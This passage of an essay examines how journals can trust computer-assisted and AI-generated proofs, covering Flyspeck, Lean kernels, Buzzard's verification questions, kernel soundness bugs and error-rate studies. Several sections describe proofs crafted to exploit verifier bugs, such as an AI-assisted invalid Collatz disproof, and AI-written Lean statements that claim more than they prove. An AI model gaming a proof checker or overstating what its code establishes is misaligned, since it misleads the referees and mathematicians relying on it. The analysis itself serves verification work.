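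The 99% seems to express the referees' confidence rather than a measured rate. But one referee who spends eight to ten hours on an ordinary paper probably couldn't justify that much confidence in it. Journals routinely accept papers after such reviews, yet the *Annals* hesitated over the Kepler proof for years.

An earlier proof of the conjecture got through review much more easily than Hales's. Wu-Yi Hsiang, of the University of California, Berkeley, announced it in 1990, and it relied on spherical geometry instead of massive computation. Reviewers for the *Annals* found difficulties, and Hsiang sent it to the *International Journal of Mathematics*. Lagarias notes that this journal received the paper in November 1992 and printed all 93 pages by the end of 1993. Hales and others then published detailed objections, and most mathematicians do not accept the proof. Anyone who had trusted Hsiang's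 proof over Hales's because it used no large computation would have chosen the wrong one, though two papers can't show which kind of proof is more reliable in general.

The *Annals* published an abridged version of Hales's proof in November 2005, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *The Changing Nature of Proof*. The full version filled a special issue of *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2006.

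Accounts differ on whether the *Annals* paper carried a warning. In 2003 the editors planned an introductory note saying it may be impossible to review proofs of this kind in full. Fukui writes that the paper appeared "with the referees' caveat". Davies (2006), in *Full proof?*, writes that the editors accepted it while admitting they could not fully confirm its contents. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, mentions no such note, but describes a general policy on computer-assisted proofs that the editors issued at the same time. The journal still displays this policy, which does not mention Hales or his paper. The evidence for a separate warning is second-hand.

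### The rule at the *Annals*

The policy appears on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page. The editors say they will consider computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important mathematical theorems". The human part of such a proof reduces the problem to one that a computer can handle, and referees check it in "the traditional manner". For the computer part, the journal examines how the authors have eliminated or minimised possible errors, but the editors do not promise that anyone will go through the code "line-by-line".

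The editors give three examples of methods: interval arithmetic against round-off error, "transparent surveyable code and consistency checks" against programming error, and repeated calculations against computer error. Surveyable code is therefore one of the methods they look for, not a separate requirement. They also mean less by "surveyable" than Tymoczko did. An interested person must be able to "readily check that the code is essentially operating as claimed", but nobody has to follow the whole computation. The journal prints the human part, and the authors supply the code, documentation and output for the journal's website.

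The importance condition makes the rule stricter about which papers the journal will consider. It makes sense as a way to ration referees' time, since Hales's proof had taken a remarkable amount of it. The condition has nothing to do with correctness, because a computer-assisted proof of a minor theorem is no more likely to be wrong than one of a major theorem.

The rule for the human part is the same as for any other proof. The rule for the computer part is more lenient in one respect, because the editors accept in advance that nobody may read every line. Referees of ordinary papers also skip lines, as Greiffenhagen found, but journals don't usually announce it. In return for this leniency, authors have to show how they guarded against the known ways that computations fail. This makes the rule an early risk-based standard, but it doesn't set a required level of confidence, so it doesn't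 settle whether 99% would be enough.

Hales's proof only partly met the rule. It used interval arithmetic to deal with round-off error. To find bugs, Hales and Ferguson wrote separate programs for the inequalities, one in C++ and the other in C, and compared them. But the proof was hardly transparent, because the code contained unexplained optimisations and readers struggled to find calculations. Hales and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the referees gave only "a passing glance" to the program of more than 2,000 lines that listed the tame networks, even though an omission from that list could have invalidated the proof.

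### Flyspeck

By then Hales had decided not to rely on the referees. In January 2003 he announced a project to write a formal proof of the whole theorem, including the computations. He called it Flyspeck, a word containing the letters F, P and K, for "Formal Proof of Kepler".

His team divided the work into the written argument and three computations: the list of tame networks, the linear programs and the inequalities. They used the proof assistant HOL Light for everything except the list of networks, which they checked in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The main groups were in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. Once they had agreed on the exact statement of a lemma, anyone could prove it. Hales writes that any formal proof of a lemma moved the project forward, "no matter where, how, or by whom" it was produced. It didn't matter where a proof came from because the kernel checked each one in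 the same way.

The team finished in August 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years, and the journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published their account in 2017. The proof is about 500,000 lines long. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but the inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours because HOL Light proves the result of every numerical operation as a theorem, which is far slower than using the processor's floating-point arithmetic. A second run of the inequalities, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, gave identical results.

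Flyspeck formalised a different proof from the 1998 one. When Hales revised the original text in enough detail for a proof assistant, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared that it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide up the space around the balls, and Hales rebuilt the argument on it. This made the text much shorter but the computations longer. Flyspeck established that the theorem is true, but because it checked the newer proof, Hales and colleagues say they can't assert that the proof the referees had struggled with, or its code, is free of errors.

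The work did uncover errors in the original proof. The most serious was an incomplete argument in the written part, at the step that let Hales treat certain regions as simple polygons. Hales's team found it while preparing the more detailed text, before any kernel had checked that step, and published a new argument to fill the gap. During formalisation they corrected hundreds of smaller errors.

The computer-generated list of tame networks turned out to be complete, though no more than 2,771 of its 5,128 entries were needed. It was correct partly by luck, because the program that produced it had a bug in a shortcut that used symmetry, but the original calculation never ran the faulty lines. The same bug later caused an early draft of the new proof to omit two networks.

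This resembles the four-colour case, where the best-known error was also in the hand-checked part. The comparison is again imperfect, because Hales's team replaced the original inequalities with a completely different set, so Flyspeck did not test the old ones. Still, the largest known gap was in ordinary mathematical prose, which under the journal's rule gets traditional refereeing, and a three-year seminar had not closed it. The referees rightly believed that the theorem was true and that the method worked, but the proof they reviewed was incomplete.

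After Flyspeck, readers still had to trust the kernels of two proof assistants and confirm that the formal statement was Kepler's conjecture. They also had to trust a modified version of HOL Light. The team had proved the inequalities in many separate sessions, and this version combined them by accepting a theorem from another session without repeating its proof, provided that all the definitions and axioms behind it matched exactly.

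Hales considers the translation between two proof assistants "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". The list of tame networks was a theorem in Isabelle, but the rest of the proof needed it in HOL Light, so the team translated the statement by hand and used it there as an assumption. If someone had copied a definition wrongly, the combined proof would have had a gap even if both proof assistants had checked their own parts correctly. The translation calls for no mathematical reasoning, so a careful reader can check it.

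The people who checked Flyspeck needed different skills from those of the original panel. Hales and colleagues write that only a small part of such an audit requires specialised mathematical knowledge, and that any trained user of the two proof assistants can do the rest. Hales reports that at least three parties ran every part of the verification: his own team, the computer scientist Josef Urban, and an anonymous journal referee.

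### What such a proof costs now

Hales compared Flyspeck's 20 work-years and 500,000 lines with what AI systems had done in 2026 in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), a guest post published on Terence Tao's blog on 9 October that year. In March the company Math Inc. announced that its AI had formalised the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, in about 500,000 lines. In September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines produced in 11 days. Hales concluded that formalisation by AI had become "a practical reality in 2026".

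Flyspeck averaged about 25,000 lines per work-year, while the Fermat project produced more than a million lines a day. These figures overstate the difference, because AI systems can write far more lines than a proof needs. Later pruning cut the 24-dimensional proof to about 200,000 lines. Flyspeck's 20 work-years also included building libraries of basic geometry and analysis, and Hales recalls that until shortly before the end, improving the mathematics was always a better use of his time than formalising it. An AI system that starts from a finished, polished proof has less work to do.

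Even with those allowances, formalisation now takes much less time and labour, which changes what a journal can reasonably require. If the *Annals* had insisted on a formal proof in 1998, it would have held up a correct theorem for sixteen years, and few authors could have found the people to do the work. If an AI system can formalise a proof in a few weeks, meeting the same requirement would take less time than getting an ordinary referee's report.

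## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

A journal that asks for and receives a formal proof still has to work out what the proof establishes. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guide in the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

### What a reader has to trust

Anyone who accepts a theorem because of a Lean proof relies on the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the formal statement.

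The kernel is the part of Lean that has to get the logic right. Other parts search for proofs, fill in details and translate readable code into the kernel's much more explicit language, and an AI system may have written that code. Mistakes in any of these do no harm as long as the kernel rejects the bad steps they produce.

Lean proofs usually use three axioms, or starting assumptions. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as a single object, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. The last is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick an object from every non-empty collection without giving a rule. Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem, so an extra one is easy to notice. The same list shows whether part of the proof is missing, because Lean records the placeholder for a missing proof as an additional axiom.

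A contradiction in Lean's logic would make every proof checked in it worthless. Hales points to a 1997 paper by B. Werner, who showed how to translate standard set theory into the kind of logic Lean uses. Werner also translated a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A mathematician who trusts set theory with those axioms therefore has good reason to trust Lean's logic too.

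Most Lean proofs take their definitions from Mathlib, a shared library. According to Hales, it has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, from more than 700 contributors. Lean's kernel accepts any well-formed definition, so it doesn't check whether a definition of "prime number" matches what mathematicians mean by the term. Mathlib's definitions are safer than new ones because experts review them and many later theorems depend on them, so a wrong one is likely to cause problems that people notice.

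Even a sound definition can contain a surprising convention. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*) give the example of the infimum, the greatest lower bound of a set of real numbers. Lean returns 0 for the infimum of the empty set, where a mathematician would call it undefined or infinite. A formal claim that a set has infimum 0 is therefore true if the set is empty.

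### Buzzard's four questions

In December 2025, Jason Rute wrote in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive that the Lean community had no clear notion of correctness for proofs from cranks or AI systems, and no guidance on how to verify an important or disputed theorem. Kevin Buzzard offered some guidance in November 2026. His Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* gives four questions to ask about any Lean code, "particularly if it is AI-generated".

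Buzzard starts by asking whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. His post contains a short Lean version that states this for natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a solution and the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed.

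People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone added the condition that a is less than zero, the theorem would cover no cases, because no natural number is negative, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

Any mathematician who knows Lean can check a two-line statement, but some statements need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. Buzzard cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of new code. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of the finite simple groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that belong to no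 infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully.

He thinks by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the statement would be false and have no proof. This argument is weaker against a definition that lets in extra groups, because a longer list is more likely to include every simple group.

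In other cases the formal statement correctly expresses a theorem, but not the paper's main one. OpenAI's October 2026 release included Lean code for 290 results, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it released the papers before some of the formalisations were complete. Still, a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean has checked its main theorem.

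Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a smaller test. The AI systems that write the website applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. After they repaired two files that no longer compiled, six kernels accepted all 26. The systems still had to correct thirteen statements on the pages that claimed more than the files proved, errors that no kernel could have caught.

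Buzzard's next question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean works through all of it and the kernel checks the proofs. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine did not have enough memory to compile it. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also advises running such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because unknown code could in principle delete a user's files.

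The third question is whether the code proves the theorem as stated. A large body of code can include its own definitions and notation, so a line that looks like a familiar theorem may mean something else. A tool called Comparator addresses this problem. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a file with the trusted statement, a file with the submitted proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator then checks that the submission proves that exact statement using only those axioms.

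The Lean guide recommends Comparator whenever a proof might be "malicious", which it defines as code written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. Ordinary compilation is enough protection when the author is honest, because an honest author may make mistakes but isn't looking for loopholes. Lean's documentation therefore treats AI proofs more strictly until a person has reviewed them.

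Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Until 2026 few people had much reason to ask.

### Bugs in the kernel and the response to them

According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof, made with AI assistance, that Lean's official kernel accepted. It was also accepted by nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language.

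Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the failure in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The official kernel omitted a check in a complicated part of its code. The version of nanoda that accepted the proof made that check but had an unrelated flaw, which its developer had already fixed in a newer version. Lean's developers posted a fix for the official kernel an hour after receiving a report on 28 July. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of processing would have caught the bad input. Someone had to send specially constructed input straight to the kernel.

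A bug of this kind is a soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a proof of something false. A single soundness bug can make every statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. The *Postmortem* also reports that OpenAI lent Lean's developers an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which found more programming mistakes in the kernel. Another user had found a soundness bug a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026). The August release notes in the Lean Language Reference list several more fixes and state that some of the bugs could also affect Comparator unless the user ran an external checker.

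Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that a second kernel is much use. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared the arrangement to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. Two days later, De Moura in effect replied, arguing that independent checking still works because Kumar's proof needed two separate bugs, and that nanoda caught every mistake found with OpenAI's system.

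De Moura's cases are bugs that people found by looking for them, while Paulson meant wrong proofs that a second checker had stopped. The Collatz case also shows that the value of a second kernel depends on where the errors come from. If errors are accidental, a single proof is very unlikely to trigger unrelated flaws in both kernels. But a person or an AI system searching for a way past both can build a proof that exploits both flaws, as happened here.

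It is unclear how often AI systems would exploit a bug in Lean unprompted. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to do so unless explicitly asked. AI has made such bugs much easier to find, which is a stronger reason for concern.

Lean's developers responded by adding kernels and proving some of them correct. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of whether each one accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones. By October 2026, Lean shipped with four kernels besides the official one (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*), and a single command runs a proof through all of them.

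One of the four, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that, if set theory is consistent, it can't accept a contradiction. The proof gives every statement con-leche accepts a meaning in set theory and shows that the statement is true there. This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof and addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed. Using con-leche adds little time, since it can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

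A correct program can still go wrong if the compiler that turns it into machine code has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking method. Con-leche and con-ron are compiled with different compilers, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug.

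Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The strongest guarantee for machine-checked proofs is therefore a machine-generated result that depends on a kernel that recently had bugs. This circularity is less serious than it looks, because con-leche's guarantee would be worthless only if a bug in the official kernel affected that particular proof and con-leche also contained a flaw that matters. People can also read the short statement of what con-leche guarantees, which is easier than reading the whole proof.

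### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI system had found a flow that does. In this solution the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit in finite time, while its total energy stays finite.

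OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had around 10,000 AI agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The written proof, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is more than 120 pages long. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the result in Lean.

A smooth outside force drives the fluid in this solution. Without that force, a fluid at rest would stay at rest. The official problem can be solved by proving any one of four statements, labelled A to D. Under A and B, smooth flow continues forever when no outside force acts, in unbounded space and in a space that repeats periodically, respectively. Under C and D, smooth flow can break down when a smooth force is allowed. The notes accompanying the Lean code, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, give two formal results,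 which correspond to C and D.

The formal result therefore matches the official problem but doesn't answer the question many people associate with it, which is whether a fluid can break down without an external force. A and C could both be true, because A concerns flows without a force and C concerns flows with one. A kernel can't determine which version of a problem matters most. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls forcing the crux and treats OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of how strong the company thinks its case is. That is speculation, since OpenAI said only that its goal was to report on its models' progress.

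The machine check settled whether the theorem is true. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that there now seems to be little doubt about the result, "even though the natural-language proof is mostly incomprehensible". Referees given only the written proof might have faced the same kind of task as the panel that gave up on Hales's proof.

The machine check did not establish that the written proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the written proof with the Lean code and found that they differ. One lemma in the written proof controls a number of derivatives of one function by using four more derivatives of another. The closest Lean version needs five more, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the two reach different bounds by different arguments, with the written proof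 relying on a published theorem that the Lean proof does not use.

Bastounis and colleagues use a much simpler example to show how this can happen. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 but the original expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. An AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it will replace a bad argument with a good one if it can. The kernel then accepts the new proof, but the original is still wrong.

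Bastounis and colleagues conclude that papers like OpenAI's need the same peer review as any other, because the Lean code shows only that the theorem is true. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. Eigner and colleagues make a similar distinction. An author who wants to know whether a result is true needs a formal version of the same statement, and the formal proof must also follow the same route as the written derivation if the author wants to know whether that derivation is right.

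Other mathematicians can safely build on the Navier–Stokes theorem, because its formal statement has a proof. But if they cite the lemma with four derivatives, they rely on a claim that the corresponding Lean code doesn't prove. The difference may be harmless, but someone has to check. Avigad and colleagues report that many of the papers in OpenAI's October release also differ from their Lean code "in subtle or significant ways".

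Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. In general, the task is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop and is itself unsolvable by any program. Journals therefore can't expect a tool that always detects a bad translation. But the theorem concerns all possible texts, so a particular statement may still be easy to translate.

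### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was a cleaner case. The zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs and equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib already contained this statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof.

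The formal statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Here n can be zero, so −2(n + 1) starts at −2, as it should. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input. A reader who accepts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can check the rest of the statement in a few minutes, although the proof is seventeen million lines long.

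Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude's help and published a log of them on the day of the release. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), all 175,187 files in the proof compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. Nanoda accepted the entire proof in about 28 minutes on a large machine, and the newest version of con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes.

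The log also records that older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they didn't support one construction in the proof. Another kernel reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. By late evening the official kernel had rechecked every file separately but was still checking the complete exported proof.

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib answered Buzzard's questions one by one in their certification the next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They report that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. A volunteer had put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, then accepted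 the proof. The kernels read it from a file of plain data, so malicious code in the original could not interfere with the checks.

An error could now remain only if several independently written programs had all wrongly accepted the same proof, or if experts had overlooked a mistake in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Few published proofs by people have had their logic checked as thoroughly. If human and machine results require the same level of confidence, another referee's reading would add almost nothing to the evidence that this theorem is true.

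### Asking for formal proofs from AI but not from people

A journal could require a formal proof with every AI-generated theorem and leave human authors to ordinary refereeing. Formalising the Navier–Stokes proof added 17 hours to an 88-hour search, about a fifth more time, which is manageable for a company that can afford 10,000 agents.

Formalising proofs has also become easier for human authors. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes taking a Lean course in autumn 2025 and probably being the worst student in it. About ten hours of classes still taught Taylor enough to check later that an AI system had correctly formalised Taylor's own papers. Taylor and a collaborator started in February 2026 and had two joint papers in Lean within a month. More than a dozen colleagues in the field have since done the same. The main requirement is a subscription to one of the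 best AI models.

Since formalisation now takes little work, AI developers can no longer say that the requirement is unreasonable, and journals can no longer exempt people just because formalising a proof would take them years. The best remaining reason to exempt human proofs is that the author has usually worked through the proof and a referee has read at least the hard parts. When nobody has read an AI system's proof, a formal proof makes up for the missing reader. But this reason depends on who has checked the proof, so it would also support requiring a formal proof for a 200-page human paper whose referee read only the introduction.

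The work needed to formalize a proof also varies between fields. An analyst may find every necessary definition in Mathlib, while a geometer working on problems related to the Hodge conjecture would first have to write thousands of lines of definitions and find experts to check them. A journal that required formal proofs in that field would delay correct theorems from people and AI systems alike.

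Avigad and colleagues, who include some of the most experienced users of Lean, warn against formalising everything as fast as possible. When the company Math Inc. used AI to generate a formal proof about sphere packing in February 2026, the team already working on the 8-dimensional case found it easier to throw the code away than to clean it up. Avigad and colleagues argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted is worth little unless other people can use it. They also say that the machine check played a "key role" for Navier–Stokes, where the truth of the result was in question. This suggests that journals should ask for formal proofs of results that are in real doubt, but not of well-understood theorems.

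A formal proof can also move the work from authors to checkers. Sutherland estimates that rerunning the full check of the Riemann proof takes about 100 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions another Lean project with more than 50 million lines and says the current way of running external kernels won't scale to that size. A journal could reasonably ask authors to supply a separate file with the statement, the exported proof and the logs from several kernels, as Sutherland did.

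Journals could ask this of everyone who submits Lean code. Comparator and the extra kernels work the same way no matter who wrote the proof, and they take few resources to run for a paper of ordinary length. Lean's guide singles out unreviewed AI proofs because of how they might fail. If every author runs the same checks, nobody has to find out whether an AI wrote the proof.

### What a kernel cannot check

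Referees still have to judge whether a result matters and whether others can read it. When a claim is unclear, someone also has to choose between its possible readings. Eigner and colleagues give the example of a paper that says "the largest value is 0.37". A formal version that takes the value to be exactly 0.37 might be false, while one that allows for rounding might be true. They recommend checking each reading separately and having the person responsible for the claim decide which was meant.

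The same gap exists outside pure mathematics. A statistics program can calculate a result correctly from the wrong sample, or with a different test from the one the paper describes.

OpenAI points out that a real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the solution in the Navier–Stokes result describes a point at which the equations stop being a good model of the fluid. The kernel confirmed what follows from the equations, but finding out how well they describe water or air under such extreme conditions would take physical theory and experiments.

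## Error rates, error costs and the threshold for acceptance

A kernel can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but many machine-generated results don't come with one. Before accepting such a result, a journal has to judge how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. The evidence on how likely these results are to be right comes from a few very different samples.

### The October release

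On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, after giving an unreleased AI model about 4,000 problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI supplied Lean code for only part of the release and warned that some of the other results could have issues. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, puts the unverified share at about half.

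OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen manuscripts. It repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and fixed an outdated citation, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

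Three papers out of 722 is 0.4%, and seventeen is 2.4%. Withdrawals and revisions count only the errors that somebody has found, so neither figure is an error rate. Refereeing the whole release would take thousands of hours, so people probably hadn't read much of it closely within a day. If they had read only 60 of the papers, three failures would mean a rate of 5% among those. The count also depends on whether the unit is papers or mistakes, since OpenAI withdrew three papers over a single mistake.

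The 4,000 problems don't give an error rate either. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but the other problems may have ended with no answer, with a wrong proof that OpenAI filtered out, or with a result not worth publishing. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives a similar warning about an earlier study of Google DeepMind's AI system Aletheia, which worked on 700 problems of Paul Erdős that a database listed as open. Some of the 13 successes that people quote as a success rate were solutions Aletheia had found in existing papers. Liu credits Aletheia with solving four open problems on its own.

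A journal needs to know what share of the papers it receives are right, which depends on how the sender chooses what to submit as well as on the model. A company that tries 4,000 problems and submits only the proofs it has good reason to trust could be as reliable as a careful human author. If it submitted every attempt by the same model, a far smaller share would be right.

One check of the October papers found many more mistakes than the withdrawals suggest. Liu describes OSVerify, a program in which one AI agent points out possible errors in a proof and another tries to confirm them. It found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined, though Liu works on the tool and so has an interest in its success. Some of the eleven theorems may still be true, because an author can often repair a proof without changing the theorem.

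### Selected successes and graded attempts

People have read OpenAI's earlier results more closely. On 1 August 2026 the company announced ten, each with a proof in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, reviewed 18 assessments of the written proofs and found no confirmed substantive error in a main result. The depth of checking varied, and three of the ten results had only one assessment each. One reviewer asked for major revisions to a proof about the volumes of convex bodies because some steps were too compressed to check. The two auditors had also contributed to the reviews, so they were partly assessing their own project.

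Error counts can be too high as well as too low, because some reported errors aren't real. In an early assessment, the project wrongly reported that a proof had confused the probability of success with the probability of failure. The manuscript marked failure with a bar over a symbol, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the objection was sound only for the altered formula.

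The August results can't show how often OpenAI's model is wrong, because the company chose them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection of ten results". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without success (Willison, 2026, on his link blog). All ten also had formal proofs, so they reveal little about the October papers that had none. Even a random sample of ten would leave the error rate uncertain, because a source that is wrong 26% of the time will still produce ten correct results in a row about one time in twenty.

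First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids this kind of selection by testing AI systems itself and grading everything they produce. For its second batch, in mid-2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues gave four systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The systems returned 39 solutions, and two or three experts graded each one without knowing which system had written it.

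Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On two others the best attempt needed major revisions, and on a problem in metric geometry no system made substantial progress. A problem counts as solved here if any of the four systems solved it, so a referee who picked one of the 39 solutions at random would have had a lower chance of getting a correct one. In the first batch, in February, experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's ten solutions correct, according to Liu. OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

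These tests show that a system can produce many wrong proofs when nobody filters its output, but they don't give an error rate for late 2026. The second batch tested models available in May on problems that other strong models had failed to solve in half an hour. Newer models may do much better, and easier problems would have raised the scores.

### Errors in ordinary papers

A journal would also need to know how often human papers are wrong. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes one attempt to measure this. Gehrunger and four colleagues had the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples. They verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

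| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the wording fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: a simple repair exists | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The number of papers with major errors fell from 39 in the earlier sample to 2 in the later one. At the earlier rate, the later sample would have contained about eight, and chance alone would produce two or fewer only about 1% of the time. So the rate probably fell, but two cases are too few to estimate precisely how far.

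More than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use in those two months, but the study doesn't show that machine-generated papers are more reliable. It divides papers by date and not by who or what wrote them. Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, which would mean there were fewer errors. Another possibility is that a model has more trouble finding errors in arguments that a model wrote, so the check would have missed more of them.

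The method also misses some errors. If a theorem is true but its proof is wrong, no counterexample exists. Some false theorems concern objects so abstract that a program is unlikely to construct a counterexample. Rivin's earlier scan of arXiv papers also missed any errors its program couldn't detect.

False alarms seem to be a smaller problem, at least in one test. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written geometry proofs, and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had wrongly treated the omission of one case as a gap. The review did not measure how many errors the judge missed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, reports that models tend to confuse serious errors with harmless typos, since both may involve only a couple of symbols.

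Papers in the best journals also contain statements that are false when read literally. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated theorems from 50 papers into Lean and then used AI models to look for mistakes. In seven of the papers, the theorem as printed was false because an assumption was missing. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and an expert reader would probably have supplied them without noticing. The models also found mistakes in the dataset's own translations of 11 other papers, even though people had already reviewed those translations.

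None of these samples includes human and machine-generated papers of the same kind that were checked in the same way. First Proof graded new AI proofs of hard problems, while Gehrunger's team searched papers that authors had chosen to post. The 5.9% therefore comes from finished papers and the First Proof results from first attempts, so the gap between them doesn't show that AI is several times less reliable.

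### Deriving the threshold

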